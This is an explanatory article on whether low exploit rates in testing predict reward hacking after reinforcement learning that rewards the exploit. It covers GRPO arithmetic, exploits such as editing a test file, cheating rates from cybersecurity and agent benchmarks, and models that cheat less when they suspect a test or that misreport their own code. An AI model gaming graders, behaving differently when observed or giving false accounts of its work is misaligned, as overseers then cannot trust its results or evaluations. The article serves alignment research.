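# Does a Low Exploit Rate in Testing Survive Reinforcement Learning That Rewards the Exploit?

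## What a low exploit rate measures and what training changes

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended. The problem is older than today's language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the course. Developers now train language models on large collections of automatically graded coding and mathematics problems, and the grading sometimes leaves a loophole. An exploit is an action that uses such a loophole to earn reward or a passing score without doing the intended task.

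Some models rarely take exploits in testing. How well that low rate predicts the behavior of the same model after more training, or of its successor, depends on what the rate measures and what the training rewards.

A hypothetical coding model receives each task as a file with an unfinished program and a file with the tests that will grade it, and it can edit both. The intended solution is to finish the program, and the exploit is to edit the test file so that any program passes. In 1,000 attempts at tasks of ordinary difficulty, the model writes 600 correct programs, fails 398 times and edits the test file twice.

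### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model builds its response to a prompt piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities that depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two attempts at the same task can therefore produce different programs. Together, the probabilities of the pieces give every possible response some chance of appearing, and researchers call the resulting distribution the model's policy. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy.

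The invented model uses an exploit in 0.2% of all its rollouts, which is its exploit rate, and has an honest success rate of 60%. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a simulator of training runs, similarly tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each prompt.

Running a model with fixed weights is called inference, which includes both ordinary use and typical tests. The thousandth rollout comes from the same distribution as the first, so editing the test file in one rollout doesn't make the model more likely to edit it in the next.

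### How testers count exploits

These tests give the model a chance to use an exploit and record how often it does. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model must complete several written tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. A made-up answer counts as an exploit if it passes and the model does not report that the description was missing. Another setting gives the model a programming problem with one faulty test, so a program must get something wrong to pass every test.

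*EvilGenie* (2025) comes closer to the invented case, since it records how often coding agents hard-code the expected answers, modify the test file or delete it. *Countdown-Code*, a testbed by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), uses the two-file arrangement itself. Models must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and they can rewrite either the puzzle or the code that checks it. Because a computer can also check the expression exactly against the original puzzle, the researchers can separate the proxy reward (the test file reports a pass) from the true reward (the expression is correct). A rollout is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

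These are all counts of actions. The United States standards institute, NIST (2025), argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A model that edits a test file because it misread the instructions therefore counts the same as one whose reasoning mentions cheating.

An exploit rate is also hard to interpret without details of how it was measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends that a report on reward hacking state the unit it counts, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The number of runs matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. A tester who sees no exploits in 300 independent rollouts can rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95%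 confidence. The invented model, with its 0.2% exploit rate, would show no exploits in 300 rollouts more often than not.

Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training and call the same behaviour in tests "specification gaming". Others, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, use "reward hacking" for both. The broader usage is convenient for asking how behaviour in tests bears on behaviour in training.

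### How training moves the distribution

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make rewarded responses more probable. The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether a response earns reward. When the verifier is an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. It replaced the usual reward model, a network that learns to predict human preferences, with a function that checks the answer. For the invented model, the verifier runs the test file, even if the model has rewritten it, and returns pass or fail.

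A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) attributes the algorithm to Shao and colleagues (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, and the verifier scores them. Each rollout's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's average, adjusted for how widely the scores spread. The algorithm then updates the weights to make rollouts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. It samples the next group from the updated policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose rollouts all get the same score provides no learning signal, no matter how many of its answers were wrong.

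Suppose the invented model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. Fifteen fail without cheating, and one edits the test file so that the test passes. That attempt scores far above the average, so the update makes editing more likely. If the other fifteen had all been correct programs, the edit would have scored the same as them, and the update would not have favoured it.

So the exploit's share of the rewarded rollouts, the hack share, matters as well as its share of all rollouts. When the model solves the task in 60% of its attempts, edits make up about one in 300 of the successes that training reinforces. On tasks so hard that it solves them in only 0.2% of attempts, the same exploit rate makes edits half of all successes.

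### The prediction and its missing premise

If a model rarely takes the exploit in testing, there is some reason to expect that later versions rarely will either. Training can't reward an exploit that never occurs, and the same updates can reinforce honest solutions instead. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models in a puzzle environment with an open loophole, and six got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat.

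But the later version has a different distribution from the one the test sampled. The invented model's 0.2% describes its policy when it was tested, and it remains a fair estimate as long as the weights and the kind of task stay the same. Applying the figure to a later version requires assuming that the training in between keeps rare behaviour rare. That is plausible if the training tasks have no loophole, or if the verifier catches the exploit and refuses reward. It is much less secure if the exploit is rewarded, because the updates then raise the exploit rate whenever exploits outscore the rest of their group. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking in these terms, as optimisation that moves probability toward outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking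 in AI*, calls it "almost tautologically true" that hacks which succeed in training strengthen the tendency in later versions.

Training that rewards an exploit raises the exploit rate almost by definition, but the definition doesn't determine how much or how fast. This rise is called amplification. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of experiments in which small models could earn hidden reward by using an arbitrary word, names three conditions for it: some rollouts in a batch must earn the hidden reward while others do not, the model must already have some chance of producing the exploit, and progress on the visible task must not dominate the update.

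The exploit rate before reinforcement learning begins only partly predicts when a policy will reach onset, the training step at which half of all rollouts hack. In the coding experiments of Deng and colleagues, a policy that hacked more at the start could reach onset later than one that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed too.

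### Why the rate was low in the first place

Identical behaviour can have different causes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run right, which looked the same as seeking the coin because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A low exploit rate is similarly ambiguous. The invented model may leave the test file alone because it doesn't find the exploit, because it finds it and declines to use it, or because it suspects a test. Training that rewards the exploit can affect each case differently.

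#### Not finding the exploit

Some models have a low exploit rate because they are too weak to reach the loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They observed that the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings and so could not reach the exploit. This kind of low rate may not last once a model becomes more skilled, even if the training that improves its skill never rewards that exploit.

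Training also involves far more attempts than a test does. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts in 325 runs, or roughly 59,000 per run. A model that edits its test file once in 10,000 attempts would do so about six times in a run of that size, even if its exploit rate never rose, and each successful edit could earn reward. An exploit that the model cannot carry out earns no reward until the model's abilities change.

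#### Finding it and declining

In this case, the model's restraint is a disposition, perhaps produced by earlier training in honesty or in following instructions. Rewarding the exploit works directly against that disposition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides a fairly direct test. Its models first went through character training, which aims to instil rules or values, and then through reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. The character training did not prevent them from hacking. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a milder erosion, in which a model being trained for general capability came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

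But a model's tendency to use exploits can also change slowly in training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits. Each model then found about 35% of a new set of exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. In separate reinforcement learning runs, smaller Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects the two results are connected.

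The comparison shows that Qwen's low exploit rate when nobody asked it to look for exploits was not simply due to a lack of ability. Qwen may have noticed the exploits and declined to use them, or it may never have looked. The difference matters for the invented model because a model that usually declines to edit the test file will still edit it sometimes, and training can reward those edits, while a model that never considers the file makes no edits to reward.

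#### Suspecting a test

A model may also hold back because the situation looks like a test. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its capability training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. They argue that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes it is being monitored, it will behave well only where it believes this.

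A model's written responses are a poor gauge of whether it suspects it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to examine six open models. In every model, the probe could tell test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. The internal signal was only weakly linked to the written remarks, and the probe alone does not show that the signal changes how a model behaves.

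Suspicion has no fixed effect on exploits either. OpenAI found reasoning about graders and oversight alongside both good and bad conduct, and a model that reasons about its grader may conclude that the grader rewards restraint or that it rewards passing by any means. Training tasks are scored, as tests are, so a wary model might avoid the exploit in training too and get no reward from it. But if the model edits the test file and passes in a few rollouts, the updates favour whatever reasoning led to the edits, including the conclusion that this grader rewards them.

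### Four quantities

Four quantities are relevant to the question, and studies often measure only one or two. The first is the starting rate, which for the invented model is the 0.2% of rollouts in which it edits the test file before the new training begins. The second is the rate of the same exploit on the same kind of task at the end of training that rewards it. The third is the exploit rate on other tasks, with loopholes that the training never contained, such as hard-coding answers where the test file is locked. The fourth is other misconduct, meaning behaviour that is not an exploit, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a monitor.

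*EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from it by reinforcement learning, used them at 13.9%. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning raised the rate. But a benchmark result cannot show whether R1-Zero's training rewarded these exploits, different ones or none. The higher rate may therefore reflect amplification of rewarded exploits, spread from other tasks or greater skill at finding loopholes.

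These quantities also do not always rise together. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on their number puzzle carried over to ordinary coding benchmarks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a similar spread in two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which learned to hack in one set of coding environments and then hacked in others with a different structure. But the same models showed essentially no undesired behaviour on evaluations of character and personality. By contrast, Rogero recounts that in earlier experiments at Anthropic, models that learned to reward hack also became much more prone to deception and to sabotage of safety research.

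## Exploit rates measured without training

Recent models use exploits in from under 1% to over 60% of test runs, depending on the model and the test. None of these tests updates the model, so each rate describes one set of weights under one set of prompts. It is a good estimate of the exploit rate at the start of later training only if the training tasks resemble the test tasks.

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

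In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its model tests. It includes a reward hacking benchmark that tests 20 models as agents carrying out ordinary tasks with software tools. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, so the category is wider than gaming a score.

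| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker's front page gives the scores for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models, and Faisal reports the rest. The seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Chance cannot explain a spread this wide. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which makes it less likely that a low score comes from training on them.

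The number of runs behind each score is less clear. If every scenario had exactly five runs, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score matches one exploit in 125 runs, but 1.1%, 4.1%, 50.9% and 62.8% are not multiples of 0.8%. Some scenarios probably have several variants and therefore more than five runs.

### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of how well models can attack computer systems. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated environment. Because breaking into systems is the assigned task, each test has a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a run as cheating if the model tries to reach the goal by a shortcut that is out of scope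 or against the rules, even if the attempt fails. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

All five models that AISI tested cheated in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports these rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and about 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview. That many runs is enough to distinguish the highest rate from the lowest, but not GPT-5.4's rate from GPT-5.5's.

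A language model read each transcript and flagged cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. Relying on the models' own answers or reasoning would probably have missed more. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

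AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, shape the rate. Five models from two developers provide only weak evidence about any trend, but the results count against the view that cheating rises steadily with capability.

In one case the institute misconfigured a task, leaving it with no honest solution. The model kept trying to cheat until it triggered a security alert. Most benchmarks contain few impossible tasks, so an average exploit rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when honest work cannot succeed.

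#### Dreadnode's 22 models

The security company Dreadnode found much higher rates on a similar kind of test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a public collection of flag-finding challenges. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The "standard" prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and prohibited certain shortcuts. The "severe" prompt prohibited more actions and told the model that the evaluation was monitored and that a correct flag obtained by cheating would count as a failure.

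A language model checked every transcript for cheating, and a pattern-matching program then searched for any the model had missed. The model rechecked cases where the two disagreed, and a human reviewer decided any that remained unresolved. The program helped because the model tended to miss cheating deep in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

Under the baseline prompt, the models tried to cheat in 167 of 506 attempts (33.0%). They passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The 37.1% figure is close to a hack share, but it may be somewhat too high because the auditors counted any pass in which the model tried to cheat, even if the cheating did not produce the flag.

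A model's exploit rate can differ considerably from the share of its passes that involve cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each tried to cheat on 10 of the 23 tasks, but cheating appeared in 8 of Opus's 19 passes and 5 of Qwen's 7. If training had rewarded every pass, exploits would have made up a larger share of the reinforced behavior in Qwen than in Opus.

Earlier audits of the same benchmark found little cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit by NIST's AI centre, which found it in about 0.3% of logs, and the Meerkat study, which found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. They attribute their higher rate partly to counting failed attempts at cheating, but that cannot explain the difference between 3.4% and 37.1%, because both figures cover only successes. It is more plausible here that, as they also suggest, the rates differ because they defined cheating more broadly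 and their baseline had no instruction against it, whereas other evaluations may include one by default.

The missing instruction also makes the baseline figure harder to interpret. The models were free to use all their tools, so some of the behavior the auditors labelled cheating broke no stated rule. A model might have avoided that behavior if it had been told what the testers wanted.

Many models refrained from cheating once they were told not to. Attempted cheating fell from 33.0% under the baseline to 18.6% under the standard prompt and 8.5% under the severe one. Honest solutions rose from 132 under the baseline to 174 under each of the other prompts, although the standard total covers only 21 models because one set of runs was invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 changed the most. It tried to cheat on 15 tasks under the baseline, 2 under the standard prompt and none under the severe prompt. Its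 honest solutions rose from 8 under the baseline to 20 under the standard prompt and 14 under the severe one, so it had evidently been taking shortcuts on tasks it could solve.

Prompts worked less well in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 tasks under the baseline, 16 under the standard prompt, and none under the severe prompt. Eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating under the severe prompt.

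The severe prompt clarifies the rules, tells the model that someone is watching, and warns that exploits will fail, which removes the benefit of cheating. Because it does all three at once, it is hard to say why it works. The warning matters most for predicting the effects of training, because an 8.5% exploit rate among models given that warning is weak evidence about how they would behave in an environment where exploits succeed.

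### The same model at different rates

Three models appear in both sets of cybersecurity tests. Both sets involve finding flags, and both count attempts to cheat as well as successes.

| Model | AISI | Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

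GPT-5.4's highest rate is more than six times its lowest, while the highest rate in any one column is at most three and a half times the lowest. The models' ranking also changes, since Opus 4.7 has the lowest rate of the three in AISI's tests but cheated twice as often as GPT-5.5 under Dreadnode's baseline. With only 23 attempts per model, that reversal could be chance.

Results from outside cybersecurity vary even more. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In Dreadnode's tests, the same model tried to cheat in 30.4% of attempts at baseline and 4.3% under the severe prompt. An exploit rate for Opus 4.6 therefore means little unless the test is named.

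Different tests sometimes give similar results. The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63% of the successes used a known solution instead of deriving one. In Dreadnode's baseline, which used different tasks, 11 of the same model's 19 passes (58%) involved cheating.

Low exploit rates also vary between tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Most of Fable's cheating occurred in two environments, and its rate was close to zero in almost all the others.

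#### The effect of what an agent has seen

A model's exploit rate can also change within a single test, depending on what else the model can see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated.

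Rejecting the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat. The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

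Vaid changed what the agents saw but not their weights. A teammate's work becomes part of an agent's prompt, and the same policy can respond very differently as a result. So testing agents in isolation may poorly estimate their exploit rate at the start of training in which they share their work.

#### The effect of how testers detect cheating

The measured rate also depends on how cheating is detected. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the benchmark's grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader appeared to be wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the differences affected what the solution did. A tester who relied on the model's explanations would have recorded a lower rate.

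One way to avoid such judgement calls is to plant loopholes that a program can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to an established set of terminal and coding tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. This gives a reliable count of the planted exploits, but the program may miss unplanned ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead gives 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts that could arise in ordinary work, such as skipping a verification step. These shortcuts may look less like bait, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

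### Telling a model that it is in a test

The clearest evidence that telling a model it is being tested can lower its exploit rate comes from a small experiment with Fable 5.2. Using a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt the model to cheat, peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

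The added sentence did not prohibit anything or change what would earn a pass, so the drop probably reflects how Fable 5.2 responds to the idea of being observed. But the experiment covers only one environment, which peralice chose because the model cheated there, and one wording, chosen because it seemed the most telling. The post describes the work as very tentative. Its original title called the model "paranoid", a description peralice later doubted.

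If the effect is real, even the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat when it did not suspect a test. The model may have recognised some honeypots without any help, and its near-zero rates in other environments could reflect either honesty or recognition. To check, peralice gave it a task from an ordinary coding benchmark with known scoring flaws and raised the target so that honest work would not easily reach it. Fable 5.2 cheated, and peralice tentatively concludes that the model exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to a narrower kind of cheating.

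OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied an earlier model than the one on Gray Swan's tracker, also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to read the results alongside its findings on whether the model detected that it was in a test.

Fable 5.2's exploit rate at the start of training may be closer to 7% if the training environments look like tests to it, and closer to 34% if they look like ordinary work. The experiment does not show what would happen to that rate after the first exploits earned reward.

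### How much a small sample can rule out

The rate of a rare exploit is hard to measure even when the tasks are representative and detection is perfect. If Astra's 0.8% represents one exploit in 125 independent runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.02% to 4.4%, or roughly one exploit in 5,000 runs to one in 23.

This uncertainty affects comparisons between the low-scoring models. If Astra had one exploit in 125 runs and Fable 5.2 had five, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in five even if their true rates were identical. Faisal gives Gray Swan's published interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is almost the same as Gemini 4 Neon's score.

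When a test finds no exploits, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the exploit rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no exploits in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model in Dreadnode's tests that never tried to cheat. It made 23 attempts under the baseline prompt, so the upper limit on its exploit rate is about 13%. The model also failed all 23 tasks, so weak ability may partly explain why it never tried to cheat.

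By the same formula, a model with a true exploit rate of 0.1% will produce no exploits in 100 runs about 90% of the time. A tester would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit. Training may include many times that number of runs.

#### Repeated scenarios

These calculations assume that every run is independent, but repeats of one scenario tend to have similar results. A model that cheats on its first attempt at a scenario is more likely than average to cheat on its second, because some scenarios elicit cheating more than others. Five repeats improve the estimate of the rate on that scenario, but five different scenarios would give a better estimate of the rate on other tasks.

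Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. With *m* repeats of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, *n* runs count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent runs. For 25 scenarios with five runs each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 125 runs to about 42. If a model showed no exploits, the upper limit on its rate would rise from 2.4% to about 7%. If all five runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 25 and the limit would be 12%.

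An average can also hide where the exploits occur. A score of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or that it cheats in 0.8% of runs on every scenario. The difference matters in training because algorithms such as GRPO compare rollouts on the same prompt. A training set full of tasks like the one bad scenario would start with an exploit rate of about 20%.

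### Changes between versions

Public tests can also compare a model with its successors. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. In AISI's tests, the three GPT models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, differed by less than three percentage points, which is within sampling error.

Whether the exploit rate rises or falls from one model version to the next can depend on the prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 on 23 tasks. When the prompt had no rule against cheating, the models attempted it on 7, 10 and 15 tasks respectively. Under the standard prompt, which included the rule, the numbers were 7, 5 and 2. The samples are small, but they suggest that later versions took more shortcuts unless prohibited and also followed the prohibition more closely. As with DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, we cannot tell what the training between versions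 rewarded from tests of the finished models alone.

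## What theory predicts for a rare exploit

Simple mathematical models give two different forecasts for an exploit that starts at a rate of 0.1%. In one, training that rewards the exploit raises it to nearly 100% of rollouts. In the other, it ends at about 0.25%. The second forecast is lower mainly because it assumes the trained model can also solve the task honestly, and honest solutions earn the same reward and compete with the exploit. In either case, training has to sample the exploit at least once before the exploit can spread.

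### Finding the exploit

If a training step contains *n* rollouts and the exploit rate is *p*, the step contains *n* × *p* exploits on average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used a training batch size of 1,024. With 1,024 rollouts per step, a starting rate of 0.1% produces about one exploit per step, and each step has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A starting rate of 0.001% produces about one exploit per 100 steps. The chance that at least one exploit has occurred reaches 95% after three steps at the higher rate and about 290 at the lower one.

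If a model uses an exploit in 0.001% of rollouts, a test of 3,000 rollouts would show no exploits 97% of the time, but a training run of 500 steps with about 1,000 rollouts each would produce about five. With fewer rollouts per step, an exploit takes more steps to appear. Deng and colleagues' runs averaged roughly 260 rollouts a step, so an exploit with a rate of 0.1% would have appeared about once every four steps.

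Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that no refinement of the algorithm helps if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a rewarded answer. They are discussing correct answers, but the same holds for exploits. A language model's exploit rate is never exactly zero, but at about a thousand samples per step, a rate of one in a trillion would yield about one exploit per billion steps.

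The exploit also has to appear in a group where some other rollouts fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if all its rollouts receive the same reward. They give the probability of a silent group as *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, where *p* is the chance that a rollout earns reward and *G* is the group size. If the model can't solve a task honestly and uses the exploit in 0.1% of rollouts, 98.4% of groups of 16 are silent, and nearly all the others contain exactly one exploit.

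Some recipes replace groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both successes and failures. This can take many rollouts when successes are rare. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that collecting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 rollouts on average, which is about 10 when *p* is 10% and 1,000 when it is 0.1%. On tasks where only the exploit earns reward, every group kept contains an exploit. A batch of 64 such groups would hold at least 64 exploits instead of the one expected from ordinary sampling, although the trainer would have to sample about 4,000 groups to fill it. In a mixed training set, honest successes on other tasks would fill most of the batch first.

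### How strongly training reinforces one success

As a formula, GRPO's advantage for rollout *i* is:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.9. Each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If half the group succeeds, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero.

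An exploit that gets an advantage of +3.9 as the only success in a group of 16 would get only +0.88 if eight of the other 15 outputs were honest successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives that a success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the success rate. A success rate of 0.1% would give an advantage of about 32, but the lowest nonzero rate in a group of 16 is one in 16, so the largest possible advantage is √15, or 3.9. With the 64 outputs per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the maximum is 7.9.

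These figures overstate how far a lone exploit moves the policy, because the large advantage applies to only one rollout in the group. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's total update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split, so a lone exploit moves the policy about half as far as an even split does, other things being equal. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, it moves the policy about a quarter as far as an even split does.

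A single success also gives a noisy training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) observes that when a group contains one success, the part of the update that favours success depends on that one rollout. If the rollout edits the test file after an unusual line of reasoning, the update favours the reasoning and the wording as well as the edit. The edit stands out from the rest only after several exploits, because they all share it.

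### How long a rare exploit takes to grow

A simple case with two possible responses illustrates how the starting rate affects the time an exploit takes to become common. The model either uses the exploit, with probability *p* and reward 1, or fails, with reward 0. Training acts on the log-odds of the exploit, θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). To raise *p* from 0.1% (θ = −6.9) to 50% (θ = 0), every training method must raise θ by 6.9, but some methods do so faster than others.

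Davis and Recht show that several common methods can be understood as climbing different functions of *p*. When θ changes, *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), and multiplying this by the slope of each function gives the speed of θ:

- Plain softmax policy gradient climbs *p* itself, so θ rises at speed *p*(1 − *p*).
- GRPO with very large groups climbs 2 arcsin √*p*, so θ rises at speed √(*p*(1 − *p*)).
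- A multiplicative update multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor at every step, so θ rises at a constant speed. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own successes, approximately climbs log *p* and behaves almost the same way while *p* is small.

The time to reach 50% is the integral of 1/speed from the starting value of θ to zero. For plain policy gradient, this gives 1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*) + 2 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is close to 1/*p* when *p* is small. For GRPO with very large groups, it gives 2(1 − 2*p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 2/√*p*. For multiplicative updates, it gives ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), or about ln(1/*p*). Times in the table are in units of 1/(learning rate).

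| Starting rate | Multiplicative | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 20 | 33 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 63 | 270 | 1,013 |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 632 | 25,800 | 100,022 |

Reducing the starting rate from 0.1% to 0.001% lengthens the time the exploit takes to become common by a factor of 1.7 under multiplicative updates, 10 under idealised GRPO and nearly 100 under plain policy gradient. How much protection a low starting rate offers therefore depends heavily on the algorithm.

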